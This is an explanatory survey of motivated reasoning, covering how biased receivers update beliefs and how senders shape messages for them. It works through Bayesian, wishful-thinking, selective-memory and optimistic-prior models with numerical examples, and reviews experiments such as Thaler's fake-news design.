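# Motivated reasoning in receivers, and how senders adapt their messages to it

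## What it means to read a message with a motive

Motivated reasoning is the tendency to process information in a way that favors the conclusion one wants to reach. Psychologists have long studied how it works in individuals. Economists and political scientists have added a sender, who chooses the words or the evidence and may know what her audience hopes to hear. They ask what she will then say and how much of the truth still reaches the audience.

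A newspaper commentator might write that undocumented immigrants in Texas have a lower violent felony rate than US-born citizens. Texas compares the two groups' crime rates directly, and between 2012 and 2018 the rate was 96.2 per 100,000 for undocumented immigrants and 213 for US-born citizens. The commentator has looked up the figure for undocumented immigrants, but her reader has not, and he supports a party whose positions would look better if that figure were low. In *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, Thaler (2021) asked American social media users about this comparison, with some in the commentator's role and some in the reader's.

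Researchers call the commentator the sender and the reader the receiver. The state is what she knows and he does not, here whether the rate is below or above 213. Her message is what she writes. His prior is the probability he gives to "below 213" before reading the message, and his posterior is the probability he gives it afterwards.

Suppose his prior is 60 percent, and suppose he thinks this commentator reports such things correctly four times in five, whichever way the truth lies. In 100 cases like this one, the rate is low in 60, and she writes "lower" in 48 of those. It is high in the other 40, and she writes "lower" in 8. So when he reads "lower", the chance that the rate really is low is 48 out of 56:

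P(low | "lower") = (0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2) ≈ 0.86

This is Bayes' rule. The legal scholar Dan Kahan writes it in odds, which makes the parts easier to see (*The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, 2016). The prior odds are 3 to 2. The likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the message is if the rate is low than if it is high, is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 6 to 1. If she had written "higher", the ratio would have been one quarter, the odds 3 to 8, and his posterior about 27 percent.

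A Bayesian receiver does this calculation the same way whatever he would like to be true. Before he opens the newspaper, he cannot expect it to make him more hopeful. He expects to read "lower" 56 percent of the time and "higher" 44 percent of the time, and the average of his two posteriors, weighted by those chances, is his original 60 percent. But as Kahan points out, Bayes' rule only determines how to use a likelihood ratio, not where the ratio comes from. The choice of ratio is one point at which a motive can affect the result. A reader who hopes the rate is low may treat good news ("lower") as stronger evidence than it is, or bad news ("higher") as weaker.

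### Kunda's account, and its limit

In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) gave the idea its standard form. She defined a motive as any wish or preference about the outcome of a piece of reasoning, and she distinguished two kinds of goal. People with an accuracy goal want the right answer, whatever it is, and use the beliefs and methods they think most appropriate. People with a directional goal want a particular answer and use those most likely to produce it. Both kinds of reasoning are strictly speaking motivated, but Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025) note in *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* that researchers mostly use the term "motivated reasoning" for cases where the directional goal dominates.

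People cannot, however, believe whatever they want. On Kunda's account, someone who wants a conclusion tries to build a case for it that would convince a dispassionate observer, and he draws the conclusion only if he can find enough support. A student who wants to think he will do well may recall his past successes more readily than his failures, and may work out a theory of why his temperament suits him to academic work. He feels objective and does not notice that he could have used the same memory to build the opposite case. He will often give up the conclusion if someone presents a strong enough argument against it.

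Hutmacher and colleagues suggest that ambiguous information leaves the most room for bias, and that people also avoid beliefs that everyday life would quickly refute. For example, someone has little reason to think himself a great athlete if the next race will show otherwise. A reader who had hoped for a high crime rate has to accept that 96 is less than 213, but he can decide that Texas is unusual or that the records miss a good deal of crime. A commentator who knows what he hopes for can also supply the justification for him.

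Kunda acknowledged that the case for biased memory search was "by no means ironclad", since most of the evidence was indirect. She took seriously the possibility that wanting a conclusion only makes people ask whether it is true. People testing any hypothesis tend to look for instances that fit it. For example, they recall extraverted things about themselves when asked whether they are extraverted, and the opposite when asked whether they are introverted. The bias might therefore come from how people ordinarily test hypotheses, with motivation affecting only which hypothesis they test, though Kunda left open whether it does more.

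### What it is easily mistaken for

Two people can read the same message without distorting it and still end up further apart, because they may have started from different priors. In an invented example from Kahan, three Democrats and three Republicans read a study supporting human-caused climate change. All six give it a likelihood ratio of 3 and update by Bayes' rule. One Democrat's belief in human-caused climate change rises from 33 percent to 60 percent, which changes that person's side. One Republican's rises from 1 percent to 3 percent. The other two Republicans had read the study before the experiment began, so it gives them no new information and their beliefs stay the same. The gap between the two parties' average beliefs grows from about 38 percentage points to about 55.

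Distrust of the source can look like motivated reasoning. If our reader thinks the commentator is no more reliable than a coin flip, the likelihood ratio is 1, and he stays at 60 percent whatever she writes. If he thinks she is well informed and trying to mislead people like him, the ratio falls below 1, and he has good reason to move away from whatever she says. Druckman and McGrath (2018), in *The Evidence for Motivated Reasoning In Climate Change Preference Formation*, argue that distrust explains most of the evidence for motivated reasoning about climate change equally well. A skeptic who dismisses a scientific report because he dislikes its conclusion ends with the same belief as one who wants the truth but does not trust scientists. They conclude that motivated reasoning is hard to identify, not that it is rare. Anyone hoping to persuade these two skeptics needs to know which is which,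 because a messenger he trusts may persuade the distrustful skeptic but not the motivated one.

Motives can also shape trust. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* models beliefs that depend on each other, such as a voter's opinions of a politician and of the newspapers that report on that politician. A voter who badly wants to admire the politician has a motive to think the newspapers are biased.

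Motivated reasoning is most closely related to confirmation bias, the tendency to favor what one already believes, whether or not one is glad to believe it. In politics people mostly believe what they would like to be true, so the two are hard to separate. They are easier to distinguish when someone believes something he hopes is false. *Mindful Economics* (Bénabou and Tirole, 2016) gives the example of a person who is insecure about his skill, his looks or his health. Confirmation bias would lead him to read ambiguous feedback as proof of the worst, while a motive to think well of himself would lead him to read it hopefully. Kahan suspects that among partisans the link between prior belief and the reading of new evidence is often spurious, because group loyalty has produced both. If he is right, changing what a piece of evidence means for the group should change how a partisan reads it,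 even if his prior stays the same.

The line between confirmation bias and motivated reasoning is even less clear than the other two. People enjoy having been right all along, and Bénabou and Tirole think this motive often explains confirmation bias about outside facts. Kunda similarly suspected that giving up a long-held belief may be as unpleasant as hearing any other bad news.

Experimenters have found ways to separate these explanations. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, gives people messages from which a Bayesian would learn nothing, so their prior beliefs give them no reason to trust one message over another. Little and Nunnari (2025), in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, use the order in which people receive information. Order should not affect a Bayesian's final belief, because multiplying the odds by 4 and then by one half gives the same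 result as multiplying by one half and then by 4. But order can matter if one piece of information, such as a party's endorsement, changes how a person wants to read the next.

### Why anyone would want a belief

In standard economics, information cannot hurt the person who receives it, because they can always ignore it. Someone who prefers a flattering belief to an accurate one must therefore get some benefit from the belief itself.

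A motivated belief can give the receiver comfort. People live with their expectations for years before they learn how things turn out, and expecting good health or a lasting marriage is easier to live with than expecting the alternative. When the preferred belief is that one's own outcome will be good, the bias is usually called wishful thinking. Self-esteem works in much the same way, except that the belief is about what sort of person one is. Group identity is a different kind of motive. Kahan observes that an ordinary citizen's opinion about climate change or gun laws has practically no effect on the climate or on crime, but can greatly affect his standing with people whose company he values. Being wrong about the facts does him almost no harm. In *Beliefs and Misbeliefs*, Bénabou (2021) predicts more generally that people will distort their beliefs more where mistakes do them little harm,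 and gives the example of voting, where one voter rarely decides anything.

Self-motivation is the reason that the economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole emphasized most. In their 2002 article, *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, a person decides whether to take on a task that requires effort c now and yields V later if it succeeds. When he decides, he multiplies everything in the future by an extra factor β below 1. If c is 30, V is 100, β is one half and there is no ordinary discounting, then the day before, he wants to make the effort if his chance of success is above 30/100, or 30 percent. When the day comes, he will do it only if the chance is above 30/(0.5 × 100), or 60 percent. If his honest estimate is 45 percent, he will give up, though the day before he would have wanted himself to go ahead. If he believed it was 65 percent, he would make the effort. But the same habit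 of overconfidence will sometimes push him into projects that he ought to drop.

In this literature, good news means news that favors whatever the receiver would like to be true, which may not be the most optimistic belief. When talent can substitute for effort, a student who needs to make himself study is better off thinking the last exam was easy, and a reader of the other party would welcome news of a high crime rate.

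Bénabou and Tirole set out in that article to bring the psychology of self-esteem into economic analysis, and Thaler credits them with developing the definition of motivated reasoning that he uses. They cite earlier work by George Akerlof and William Dickens, who in 1982 modeled people with preferences over their own beliefs, and by Juan Carrillo and Thomas Mariotti, who showed in 2000 how a person might manage his own information to restrain his later self. Bénabou and Tirole's model already describes communication, between a person's earlier and later selves. The earlier self decides which bad news to pass on, and the later self, who knows his memory is selective, decides how far to trust what he remembers.

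### Three ways to send a message

When the sender is another person, a great deal depends on what she is able to do with the truth.

The commentator may be free to write "lower" or "higher" regardless of what she found, and the reader can't check. Economists call this cheap talk because, in the basic case, she faces no penalty for what she writes and her words don't commit her to anything. How much the claim persuades the reader depends only on his view of her, so he has to consider when she would write "lower" and whether she would have written it whatever she found. Some models add a deterrent, such as a distaste for lying, which makes her claim a little more informative.

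In a disclosure game, the sender cannot state a falsehood, usually because she holds evidence that the reader could verify. With the Texas table in front of her, she can print it, say only that the rate is below 300, or write about something else that week, but she cannot print a table with different numbers. The reader has to interpret what she left out, and he is skeptical if he takes a vague or missing figure as a sign that the truth does not suit her.

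In persuasion with commitment, the sender chooses a test or report before she knows the rate, and commits to publishing the result. She might commission a study that always reports "low" when the rate is low, but also does so one time in four when the rate is high. The reader knows how the study works. If it reports "low", a Bayesian who initially gave a low rate a 60 percent probability moves to 0.6/(0.6 + 0.4 × 0.25), which is again about 86 percent. If it reports "high", he knows that the rate is high. The sender influences his belief through her choice of study, without lying.

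### Equilibrium

In his calculation at the start, the reader assumed that the commentator is right four times in five. But she chooses how often to tell the truth, and her choice may depend on how she expects him to react. Economists deal with this circularity by looking for an equilibrium, a pair of strategies, one for each party, such that neither could do better by changing strategy while the other's stays the same. In the usual version, both also understand what the other is doing.

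Suppose the commentator dislikes lying and likes to be believed. In a truthful equilibrium, she writes "lower" when the rate is lower and "higher" when it is higher, and the reader believes her. She gains nothing by lying to a reader who believes whatever she writes, and because she tells the truth, he is right to believe her. In a pooling equilibrium, she writes "lower" in every state. A Bayesian reader who understands this learns nothing from the message, so his posterior stays at 60 percent. His reaction to "higher" must also deter her from writing it. If he would take it for a lie, and she cares enough about being believed, she will write "lower" even when she knows it is false. Both equilibria can exist in the same game.

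These cases differ in informativeness, which is how much the message can improve a Bayesian's guess, given what the sender actually does. Without a message, a reader who guesses "below 213" expects to be right 60 percent of the time. Pooling leaves that figure unchanged, and truth-telling raises it to 100 percent. The commentator who is right four times in five raises it to 80 percent, and the commissioned study raises it to 90 percent.

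When a reader has a motive, the sender's choice of message depends on how biased she thinks he is. How he should interpret the message depends on a higher-order belief, which here is his belief about how biased she thinks he is. He may be wrong about this, for example if he supposes that she is writing for a fair-minded reader when she thinks he is a partisan and writes for one.

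## How a motivated receiver turns a message into a belief

Suppose the newspaper reader who hopes for a low crime rate initially puts the chance that crime is lower at 50 percent, and still thinks the commentator reports correctly four times in five, whether crime is lower or higher. A Bayesian would move to 80 percent after reading "lower" and to 20 percent after reading "higher". Economists have built several models of how a motivated reader departs from those numbers. All of them use Bayes' rule somewhere, but the motive may affect the final belief, the weight given to the evidence, the memory of the evidence or the prior, depending on the model.

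### Accuracy against comfort

In Thaler's model, the reader gives a rating a, between 0 and 1, for how likely the message is to be true. Part of his payoff rewards accuracy. He gets 1 − (1 − a)² if the message is true and 1 − a² if it is false. If he thinks the message is true with probability p and cares only about this score, he does best by reporting p. But he also likes believing good news, which adds λa to his payoff, and doubting bad news, which adds λ(1 − a). Here λ is the strength of his bias.

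After good news he therefore chooses a to maximize

p[1 − (1 − a)²] + (1 − p)[1 − a²] + λa

As a rises, this total changes at the rate 2p − 2a + λ. This rate is zero at the best rating, so a = p + λ/2. After bad news the comfort term has the opposite sign, so a = p − λ/2. If either formula gives a number above 1, he chooses 1, and if it gives a number below 0, he chooses 0.

Let λ be 0.3. A Bayesian would give either message a 0.8 chance of being true, but this reader gives "lower" 0.95 and "higher" 0.65. Doubting "higher" means believing that the rate is low, so his belief in a low rate is 0.95 after good news and 1 − 0.65 = 0.35 after bad news, each 0.15 above the Bayesian's. If both had started with a 0.6 belief in a low rate, the Bayesian's would rise to about 0.86 after "lower". Adding 0.15 would put this reader's above 1, so he would be certain that the rate was low even though he expects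 the sender to be wrong one time in five.

The formula produces a moderate bias because moving the rating by d adds λd in comfort but loses d² in accuracy, which is small at first and then overtakes the gain. With λ at 0.3, a distortion of 0.01 gains 0.003 and loses only 0.0001. The net gain is largest at 0.15, where he gains 0.045 and loses 0.0225, and at 0.30 the gain and loss are equal. Thaler also allows λ to be negative, which describes someone who believes bad news more readily than good.

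### Why a Bayesian's average belief stays put

Take 100 cases like this one, with a low rate in 50 of them. The commentator writes "lower" in 40 of the low cases and 10 of the high ones, and "higher" in the remaining 10 low cases and 40 high ones. Her messages sort the cases into two piles of 50, one with 40 low rates and one with 10. There are still 50 low rates in all, so a Bayesian's two posteriors, 80 percent and 20 percent, must average 50 percent. In general,

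P("lower") × P(low | "lower") + P("higher") × P(low | "higher") = P(low)

Each product on the left is the chance that the rate is low and she sends that message. She always sends one of the two messages, so the products add up to the total chance that the rate is low. The same holds for any prior, any number of messages and any degree of reliability, as long as the reader weights each posterior by the chance he assigns to that message.

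A reader who expected the newspaper to make him more hopeful on average would already have a reason to be more hopeful before opening it. Economists who study persuasion call a set of posteriors "Bayes-plausible" when it averages back to the prior (e.g. Augias and Barreto, 2022, *Persuading a Wishful Thinker*). Thaler's reader breaks this rule because his posteriors, 0.95 and 0.35, average 0.65, which is above his prior of 0.5. Someone who knows his λ and thinks a low rate and a high one equally likely can predict that the newspaper will raise his hopes by 15 percentage points on average.

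But a reader can pass this test without being a Bayesian. A reader who ignores every message passes it. So does one who starts at 50 percent and gives both messages too little weight, ending at 70 percent after one and 30 percent after the other.

### Unequal weights on the evidence

Bayes' rule is easiest to adjust in its logarithmic form, which adds the logarithm of the likelihood ratio to the logarithm of the odds. For our reader, "lower" adds log 4 and "higher" subtracts log 4. In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and colleagues (2022) study how people depart from these steps when they receive feedback on their own ability. They call it asymmetry when people give good news more weight than bad, and conservatism when people move too little overall.

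Suppose the reader updates fully after good news but takes only 0.6 of the full step after bad news. After "lower," his belief rises to 80 percent, as it should. After "higher," his odds are multiplied by (1/4) to the power of 0.6, or about 0.44, so his belief falls to 30 percent rather than 20. His two posteriors average 55 percent.

Here the bias scales with the evidence, whereas in Thaler's model it is a fixed amount. Suppose the commentator is right only half the time. Her message then has a likelihood ratio of 1, whose logarithm is zero. Multiplying zero by 0.6 leaves it at zero, so the reader who weights evidence unequally stays at 50 percent. Thaler's reader gives "lower" a 0.65 chance of being true and "higher" a 0.35 chance, so he ends up 65 percent confident in a low rate whichever one she writes.

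The effect of unequal weights also accumulates. After one "lower" and one "higher" from equally reliable, independent commentators, a Bayesian is back at 50 percent and our reader is at 64. After ten of each, his odds are 256 to 1 in favor of "lower". He can even become more confident in something false as he reads more. Suppose the rate is in fact high. If the commentators are right 80 percent of the time, ten messages will typically include eight "highers" and two "lowers". These move him two steps toward the false belief and 4.8 steps away from it, so he eventually learns the truth. But if they are right only 60 percent of the time, he typically gets six "highers" and four "lowers", which move him four steps toward the false belief and only 3.6 away. With a weight of 0.6 on bad news, he tends to become more certain of the false belief whenever the messages are less than 62.5 percent reliable.

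### Wishful thinking at a psychological cost

Neither model explains how large the motive should be. Caplin and Leahy (2019), in *Wishful Thinking*, derive it from what the receiver stands to gain. He enjoys looking forward to good outcomes, so he wants to give them a high probability. But the further his belief departs from the Bayesian one, the harder it is to sustain against the evidence. They measure that difficulty with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another, and they divide it by a number that Augias and Barreto call ρ. A higher ρ makes self-deception easier. The receiver then picks the belief with the best balance of anticipated payoff and psychological cost, and the solution is short:

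chosen probability of a state ∝ Bayesian probability × exp(ρ × payoff in that state)

With two states, this multiplies the Bayesian odds on the good state by exp(ρ × the difference in payoff). If ρ times the difference is 1, our reader multiplies his odds by 2.72, and his belief in a low rate is 92 percent after "lower" and 40 percent after "higher". If the difference in payoff were twice as large, his belief would be 97 percent after "lower" and 65 percent after "higher". Reversing the sign of ρ describes a worrier, whose beliefs tilt toward the worst state. Economists use that version to model people who want their decisions to work reasonably well even if their view of the world is wrong.

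This reader was already wishful before he opened the newspaper. His odds of 2.72 to 1 put his initial belief at 73 percent, and the two beliefs he could hold after reading it average only 66 percent. The news disappoints him on average because evidence leaves him less room for hope. Caplin and Leahy conclude that wishful thinkers prefer to learn things late, at least when learning sooner would not help them make a decision.

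They use this to explain procrastination. Someone can do a task today at a cost of 1, or wait. If he waits, he has an even chance of being free tomorrow, when the task will cost him 0.5. Otherwise he will be busy and have to do it later at a cost of 2. Waiting costs 1.25 on average, so he should do the task today. But with ρ at 1, someone who has decided to wait will put the chance of being free at 82 percent and expect a cost of 0.77. Adding the psychological cost of the distortion brings the total to 0.99, which is still just below 1, so he puts the task off.

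The receiver's belief also depends on what he decides to do. Augias and Barreto give the example of a preventive treatment for a disease. Suppose the risk of infection is either 10 percent or 90 percent, and falling ill lowers the receiver's payoff by 2. The treatment lowers it by 0.5 and prevents four infections in five. Without the treatment, his expected payoff is −0.2 if the risk is low and −1.8 if it is high, so he has much to gain from believing the risk is low. With it, the payoffs are −0.54 and −0.86, so he has much less to gain from that belief. If ρ is 2 and the evidence makes the two risks equally likely, he will put the chance of high risk at 35 percent if he takes the treatment and at 4 percent if he does not. A Bayesian would take the treatment, since his expected loss is 0.7 with it and 1.0 without it, but the wishful receiver skips it.

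Both pairs of economists show that a motivated receiver acts exactly like a Bayesian with a greater taste for risk, so his choices alone can't reveal that his beliefs are wrong. To find the bias, a researcher has to ask him what he believes.

In another version of Caplin and Leahy's model, the receiver distorts how he reads each message rather than his final belief. He decides how likely the commentator would have been to write "higher" if the rate were low, then applies Bayes' rule. With the same even prior and ρ times the payoff difference again equal to 1, he puts the chance of a low rate at about 91 percent after "lower" and 30 percent after "higher". This version produces roughly the unequal weights of Möbius and colleagues without assuming them. It can also produce polarization, in which two people with different priors read the same message and each becomes more confident in his own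 view.

*Wishful Thinking is Risky Thinking* (2023) proves that beliefs tilt toward high-payoff states under a broad class of cost measures, not just the Kullback-Leibler measure. Under Kullback-Leibler, a receiver always gives every possible state some probability, but under some of the other measures he may give an unpleasant state zero probability, which the paper calls "cognitive censoring".

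### Forgetting bad news

Charles Darwin made it a rule to write down at once any fact that went against his results, because he had noticed that he forgot such facts more easily than favorable ones. Bénabou and Tirole quote him at the start of their article on self-confidence. In their model, a person can make his later self less likely to remember bad news, but the later self is Bayesian and takes this into account when he remembers no bad news.

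Suppose that in the same 100 cases the reader forgets half of the "highers" he reads, and afterwards cannot tell those cases from the ones in which he read "lower". He will have no bad memory in 75 cases, the 50 "lowers" and the 25 forgotten "highers". The rate is low in 45 of them, so if he knows how often he forgets, he will put the probability of a low rate at only 60 percent. In the other 25 cases he remembers "higher" and puts it at 20 percent. His average across all 100 cases is 50 percent, so his beliefs still obey the rule for averages even though his memory is biased. If he trusted his memory completely, he would be at 80 percent in the 75 cases and would average 65 percent, the same as Thaler's reader.

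A reader who has forgotten bad news gains from this, because his belief is at 60 percent instead of 20. But the same habit hurts him when the news was good, because he can never be sure that he hasn't forgotten bad news, so his belief is at 60 percent instead of 80. Bénabou and Tirole call this the spoiling of good news by self-doubt, and it is one reason they think positive thinking can be self-defeating. The example also shows how most people can be too hopeful without breaking Bayes' rule, since three readers in four end up above their prior and the fourth ends up well below it.

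How much bad news someone forgets can depend on how much he expects himself to forget. If he will later assume that remembering no bad news means there was none, forgetting risks making him badly overconfident, and he may do better to remember. If he will later doubt his memory anyway, the risk is smaller and he may as well forget. The same person can therefore settle into either pattern.

### Choosing a prior

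Brunnermeier and Parker (2005), in *Optimal Expectations*, drop the psychological cost. False beliefs then do harm only by leading to worse decisions. A person holds the beliefs that make his life best on average, counting both what happens to him and how he feels while anticipating it, and he acts on those beliefs as if they were true. For example, an optimist about his future income enjoys the prospect of being rich but saves too little.

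They show that a little optimism usually makes people better off. Someone who is already making the best decision loses very little by moving slightly away from it, while the pleasure of anticipation grows in proportion to the bias. Thaler's reader, for example, gained thirty times as much as he lost from a distortion of 0.01.

In this model, the person's bias lies entirely in his prior, and he reads every message correctly. If our reader's prior odds are 2 to 1 when they should be even, his belief will be 89 percent after "lower" and 33 percent after "higher". A wishful thinker of Caplin and Leahy's kind who doubles his odds would report the same figures, so a researcher could not tell the two apart from their answers to one message. She could tell them apart by changing the stakes after they have read it, which would change the wishful thinker's belief but not our reader's.

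### Where the models disagree

The table shows how strongly each reader believes the rate is low after reading a message that is right four times in five. The sizes of the biases are illustrative, so the rows do not show which motive is strongest.

| Reader | After "lower" | After "higher" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy against comfort, λ = 0.3 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
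| Unequal weights, 0.6 on bad news | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Wishful thinking, odds multiplied by 2.72 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| Selective memory, half of bad news forgotten, reader aware of it | 0.60 | 0.40 (0.60 or 0.20) | 0.50 |
| Optimistic prior, 2 to 1 | 0.89 | 0.33 | 0.61 |

Whether higher stakes increase the bias depends on whether the receiver has more to hope for or more to lose from being wrong, and often one change does both. Suppose the disease in the earlier example becomes twice as severe. For Caplin and Leahy's receiver, the two states are further apart, and if he skips the treatment, his belief that the risk is high falls from 4 percent to 0.2 percent. In Brunnermeier and Parker's model, the pleasure of expecting good health doubles, but the expected loss from wrongly skipping the treatment rises from 0.3 to 1.1, which gives him more reason to hold an accurate belief. Brunnermeier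 and Parker point out that weather forecasters and people who publish gambling odds make very accurate predictions. In Thaler's model, doubling the reward for accuracy halves the bias. Augias and Barreto cite an experiment by Coutts (2019) that favors a psychological cost over the cost of bad decisions.

*Bayes or Pascal?* (Rigoli, 2026) proposes a psychological model in which stakes matter even more. In this model, the mind first calculates Bayesian probabilities and then unconsciously accepts the hypothesis with the higher expected value, much as Pascal argued that one should bet on God. For instance, someone may give climate change a probability of only 20 percent. If accepting it is worth 10 to him when it is true and 2 when it is false, its expected value is 3.6, so he will believe in it if the alternative has an expected value of 2. An oil executive who would have to give up profitable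 business if he accepted climate change might need far stronger evidence.

The models also differ on how readers respond to conclusive evidence. If the commentator prints the official table, a reader who gives bad news 0.6 of its weight will still accept it, because any fraction of conclusive evidence is conclusive. Caplin and Leahy's reader will too, since multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that nobody can believe the impossible, so a person can be sure of winning the lottery only if he has a ticket. But Thaler's reader rates bad news at 0.85 even when he should be certain it is true. That fits badly with Kunda's view that people give up a conclusion they can no longer justify, and the formula is probably best treated as an approximation for less clear-cut cases. It still matters for a sender who wants to be believed, because under this formula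 even a perfectly honest sender will not be fully believed when the news is bad.

Finally, the models differ on whether the receiver knows that he is biased. Brunnermeier and Parker assume that he does not, and so cannot work backward from his beliefs to the true probabilities. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, the later self knows that his memory is selective and corrects for it. Caplin and Leahy's receiver foresees how a choice will change his beliefs, though they also consider a naive receiver who does not. The naive receiver might accept a small gamble, become more confident of winning because he now has money on it, and then accept a larger gamble that he would have refused at the start. Thaler lets the receiver be right or wrong about his own λ, but assumes that the receiver thinks it is smaller than the sender does and expects her to share his estimate.

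## Do people trust good news more than bad?

In all of these models, people lean toward beliefs they would like to hold. A researcher can't establish that real people do this just by showing partisans a news item and finding that those who welcome it think it more likely to be true, because Bayesians with no such motive could give the same answers.

Suppose a reader does not care how the Texas figures turn out, but he remembers an earlier report and already gives a low crime rate an 80 percent probability. He thinks the commentator is right four times in five. If she writes "lower", the chance that she is right is

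(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

If she writes "higher", it is only 0.16/0.32, or 50 percent. For a reader who starts at 20 percent, the two figures are swapped. So if one party's supporters mostly start at 80 percent and the other's at 20, each side will put much more trust in the news that suits it, even though nobody has distorted anything.

### Why partisan reactions prove little

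Druckman and McGrath call this the observational equivalence problem and show how it affects several well-known findings about climate change. For example, Feldman and colleagues found that people who were certain about global warming later chose less conservative media. They may have wanted to hear that they were right, or they may have wanted the outlets they thought most accurate. People tend to find a source credible when it shares their views, so both explanations predict the same choices.

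Different reactions to the same message do not prove motivated reasoning. Bolsen and Druckman told Americans about the scientific consensus on climate change. Belief in human-caused climate change rose among Democrats and among Republicans who knew little about politics or science, but not among knowledgeable Republicans. This could be motivated reasoning, since the knowledgeable Republicans may have had the firmest views to protect. But they may instead have had a settled low opinion of climate scientists, and a Bayesian with that opinion would hardly change their belief either.

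Even a message that backfires is hard to interpret. Zhou showed Republicans one of eight messages in favor of government action on climate change. None increased their support, and three reduced it. Druckman and McGrath point out that a Republican might have thought the message was meant for people with opposite interests, which would give a Bayesian reason to move away from the advice too.

A better test is to change people's goals while keeping the information the same. Bolsen and colleagues did this in a study of opinions about a 2007 American energy law. When they asked people to justify their position on the law, party endorsements did not affect people's opinions. Without that request, people supported the law if their own party endorsed it and opposed it if the other party did. This is some of the best evidence in this area that motives matter. However, some participants were asked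 to justify their party affiliation instead, which may have encouraged them to show support for their party rather than report what they believed.

### Feedback about oneself

Experimenters can avoid some of these problems by giving people feedback on their own qualities. They can ask for a person's belief beforehand and set how reliable the feedback is, so they can work out what a Bayesian would conclude from it.

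Eil and Rao (2011), in *The Good News-Bad News Effect*, gave people information about their intelligence and their looks. After good news, people followed Bayes' rule fairly closely when updating their beliefs. After bad news, they took little account of how strong the evidence was, reacted much less predictably, and became averse to learning more. On a neutral subject, the direction of the news made no difference.

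In *Managing Self-Confidence*, Möbius and colleagues found that people who received feedback on their ability gave more weight to good news than to bad (asymmetry) and changed their beliefs too little in response to either (conservatism). Both biases were much weaker in a control experiment that did not involve people's egos, which suggests that wanting to think well of oneself caused a good part of them.

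Other researchers have looked for the same asymmetry and not found it. In *The Fake News Effect*, Thaler lists three papers in which people updated more from good news than from bad: the two discussed above and one by Charness and Dave. He lists five that found no such asymmetry, by Ertac, Kuhnen, Coutts, Barron, and Buser and colleagues. Coutts compared questions about people's own qualities, questions about money and neutral questions. Updating was asymmetric in all three, so the pleasantness of the news cannot explain the asymmetry.

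Barron's *Belief updating* (2020) tests whether money is enough to produce the bias. Participants were given the prior probabilities. Some would earn more if one state turned out to be true, which made evidence for that state good news. For others, the stakes were the same in both states. Participants showed no sign of asymmetry, and on average they updated much as Bayes' rule requires. This counts against wishful thinking about small sums of money. However, people in a laboratory have little time to enjoy looking forward to a payment, and in Caplin and Leahy's model the bias comes only from that enjoyment.

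Studies have continued to disagree. In *Belief-Based Utility and Signal Interpretation*, Kozakiewicz (2024) again found a strong asymmetry between how people respond to good and bad feedback. Results from a control condition suggested that the feelings produced by the feedback were a cause.

The results may be mixed partly because people react too little to almost any feedback, which makes an asymmetry harder to see. Benjamin's 2019 review of research on probabilistic reasoning found that people in experiments of this kind consistently update too little. The newspaper reader who gave bad news 0.6 of its weight rose by 30 points after "lower" and fell by 20 after "higher", a difference of about 10. If he gave each kind of news only a third of the weight he gave it before, he would rise by about 11 points or fall by 7. A small experiment could easily miss that difference of 4 to 5 points.

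The evidence on memory is more consistent. Thaler cites work by Zimmermann and by Chew, Huang and Zhao on how people recall information. Some of the bias may therefore arise after a person reads the message, as in Bénabou and Tirole's model of forgetting.

### A message that tells a Bayesian nothing

Thaler based his uninformative messages on people's own guesses. In one question, he reminded people that the American murder and manslaughter rate was 54 per million in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. He expected Democrats to prefer a low answer and Republicans a high one.

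A participant first guesses the median of his beliefs, the number he thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low. His payment gives him a reason to do so because he loses one point for each unit he is off. If he thought the answer was more likely to be above his guess than below it, he would expect to gain by guessing higher.

Suppose a participant guesses that the answer to a question is 56. A computer then randomly picks one of two sources, True News, which always tells the truth, or Fake News, which never does. He sees a message that the answer is greater or less than 56, but not which source sent it. He then rates the chance that it came from True News, from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10.

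"Greater than 56" comes from True News if the answer is above 56 and from Fake News if it is below. He has just said that these are equally likely. If he also thinks each source equally likely, then

P(True News | "greater") = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

The calculation for "less than 56" is the same. If he had thought at the start that True News sent 60 percent of the messages, he would give each message a 60 percent chance of coming from True News. However much a Bayesian trusts the sources, he has no reason to trust one message more than the other.

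A participant's prior no longer matters, because the message is about his own guess. A Democrat who guesses 50 and a Republican who guesses 56 see different messages, but each judges a claim he thinks is equally likely to be true or false. The design also rules out some explanations based on error without motive. Someone who updates too little, or who clings to what he already believes, should still rate the two messages the same.

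No person chose the messages, so participants did not have to consider what a sender wanted them to believe, unlike receivers in Thaler's *The Supply of Motivated Beliefs*, where the senders are human. The sources also could not stay silent, so participants never had to guess the reason for a silence.

Thaler ran the experiment in June 2018 on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Of the 1,300 Americans who finished, 987 passed the attention and comprehension checks. Of these, 627 rated the Democratic Party higher and 270 the Republican Party, and Thaler left the other 90 out of most of the analysis. There were nine political topics:

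- crime under Obama
- upward mobility
- racial discrimination in hiring
- boys' and girls' grades in mathematics
- refugees and violent crime
- scientists' views on climate change
- Australia's gun laws
- the party affiliation of journalists
- whether Democrats or Republicans had done better on the quiz itself

On average, people rated news that suited their party 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than news that did not (standard error 0.6). The effect was clear on eight of the nine topics. Compared with news on neutral questions, such as the latitude of the center of the United States, people trusted welcome news 3.7 points more and unwelcome news 4.8 points less. Thaler estimates that the gap grew with partisanship, from about 4 points for someone who liked the two parties equally to 14 points for someone who gave one party the highest possible rating and the other the lowest.

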